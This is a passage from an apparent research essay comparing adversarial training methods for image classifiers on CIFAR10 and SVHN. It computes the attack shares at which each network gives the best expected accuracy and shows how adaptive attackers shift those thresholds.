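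DALE comes closest to showing an advantage. It beats PGD training on clean accuracy and on accuracy under PGD, by 0.5 and 3 points respectively on CIFAR10 and by 2.7 and 7 points on SVHN (93.9% clean and 52.0% under PGD). It is also 1.6 points above the yardstick. But Robey and colleagues' TRADES network scored 80.4% clean and 48.5% under PGD, and that clean accuracy is 4.5 points below what Zhang, Yu and colleagues got at the same level of robustness. Because two groups running the same method got results that far apart, DALE's 1.6-point lead is hard to interpret.

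DALE also combines sampled attacks with a changing weight on clean accuracy, so its success can't be credited to the sampling alone. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, reports that loosening DALE's trade-off parameter raises robustness but lowers clean accuracy, so the two goals still conflict within the method.

A proper test would require training each method at several settings, with the same network and the same number of passes through the data, and plotting clean accuracy against accuracy under a strong attack. Zhang, Yu and colleagues did this for TRADES. Most papers on averaging report only one point per method, which can't show whether the method gives a better trade-off or only a different point on the same curve.

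### How many inputs would an attacker have to change?

A defender may still prefer a less robust network if she expects few attacks. When the attacker changes a share $\pi$ of the inputs, her expected accuracy is

$$(1-\pi)\times\text{clean accuracy}+\pi\times\text{robust accuracy}.$$

If one network's clean accuracy is $g$ points higher than another's and its robust accuracy is $\ell$ points lower, it has higher expected accuracy whenever the probability of attack, $\pi$, is below $g/(g+\ell)$. Abram's accuracy is 9.74 points higher than that of Ding and colleagues' FGSM network on clean inputs and 32.43 points lower under PGD, so Abram is better when $\pi$ is below 0.23.

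A defender who expects 10% of inputs to be attacked would do better with Robey and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-18 than with Abram. The ResNet-18 has the higher expected accuracy whenever $\pi$ is below 0.74, so Abram is not the best choice at any share when compared with both the ResNet-18 and the FGSM network. At the share where Abram and the FGSM network break even, both have an expected accuracy of about 53%, compared with about 78% for TRADES with a weight of 0.2.

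The half-attacked networks do better by this measure. At a radius of 8/255, Tsipras and colleagues' half-attacked network is the best of their three when $\pi$ is between 0.17 and 0.54. This range includes the share of attacked inputs in its training, as we would expect if training on the right mixture works.

Among the networks in Robey and colleagues' CIFAR10 table, the choice depends on $\pi$ as follows.

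| Share of inputs attacked | Best network | Clean (%) | PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.13 | Ordinary | 94.4 | 1.3 |
| 0.13 to 0.17 | Entropic objective | 93.2 | 8.9 |
| Above 0.17 | DALE | 84.8 | 50.0 |

The entropic objective is the best choice only for a narrow range of $\pi$, where it leads the next best network by at most 0.3 points. CVaR training doesn't appear, because the ordinary network beats it on both measures, but on SVHN it would be the best choice for $\pi$ below about 0.02.

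These calculations count every mistake equally. If a mistake on an attacked input does ten times as much harm as one on a clean input, the robust loss $\ell$ is multiplied by ten, and the break-even share for Abram against the FGSM network drops from 0.23 to 0.03. A bank or the operator of a spam filter would want to weight mistakes by their own estimates of harm before using any of the thresholds above.

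They also hold $\pi$ fixed whichever network the defender deploys. But attackers who learn that a network is easy to fool have more reason to attack it. Suppose, as an invented example, that $\pi$ is 0.3 times the network's error rate under attack. The FGSM network then has 17% of its inputs attacked and an expected accuracy of 53.6%. If the defender measures that 17% and assumes it won't change, she will expect 56.2% accuracy from Abram and switch to it. But Abram fails on 89% of attacked inputs, so the share of inputs attacked rises to 27% and her expected accuracy falls to 50.9%.
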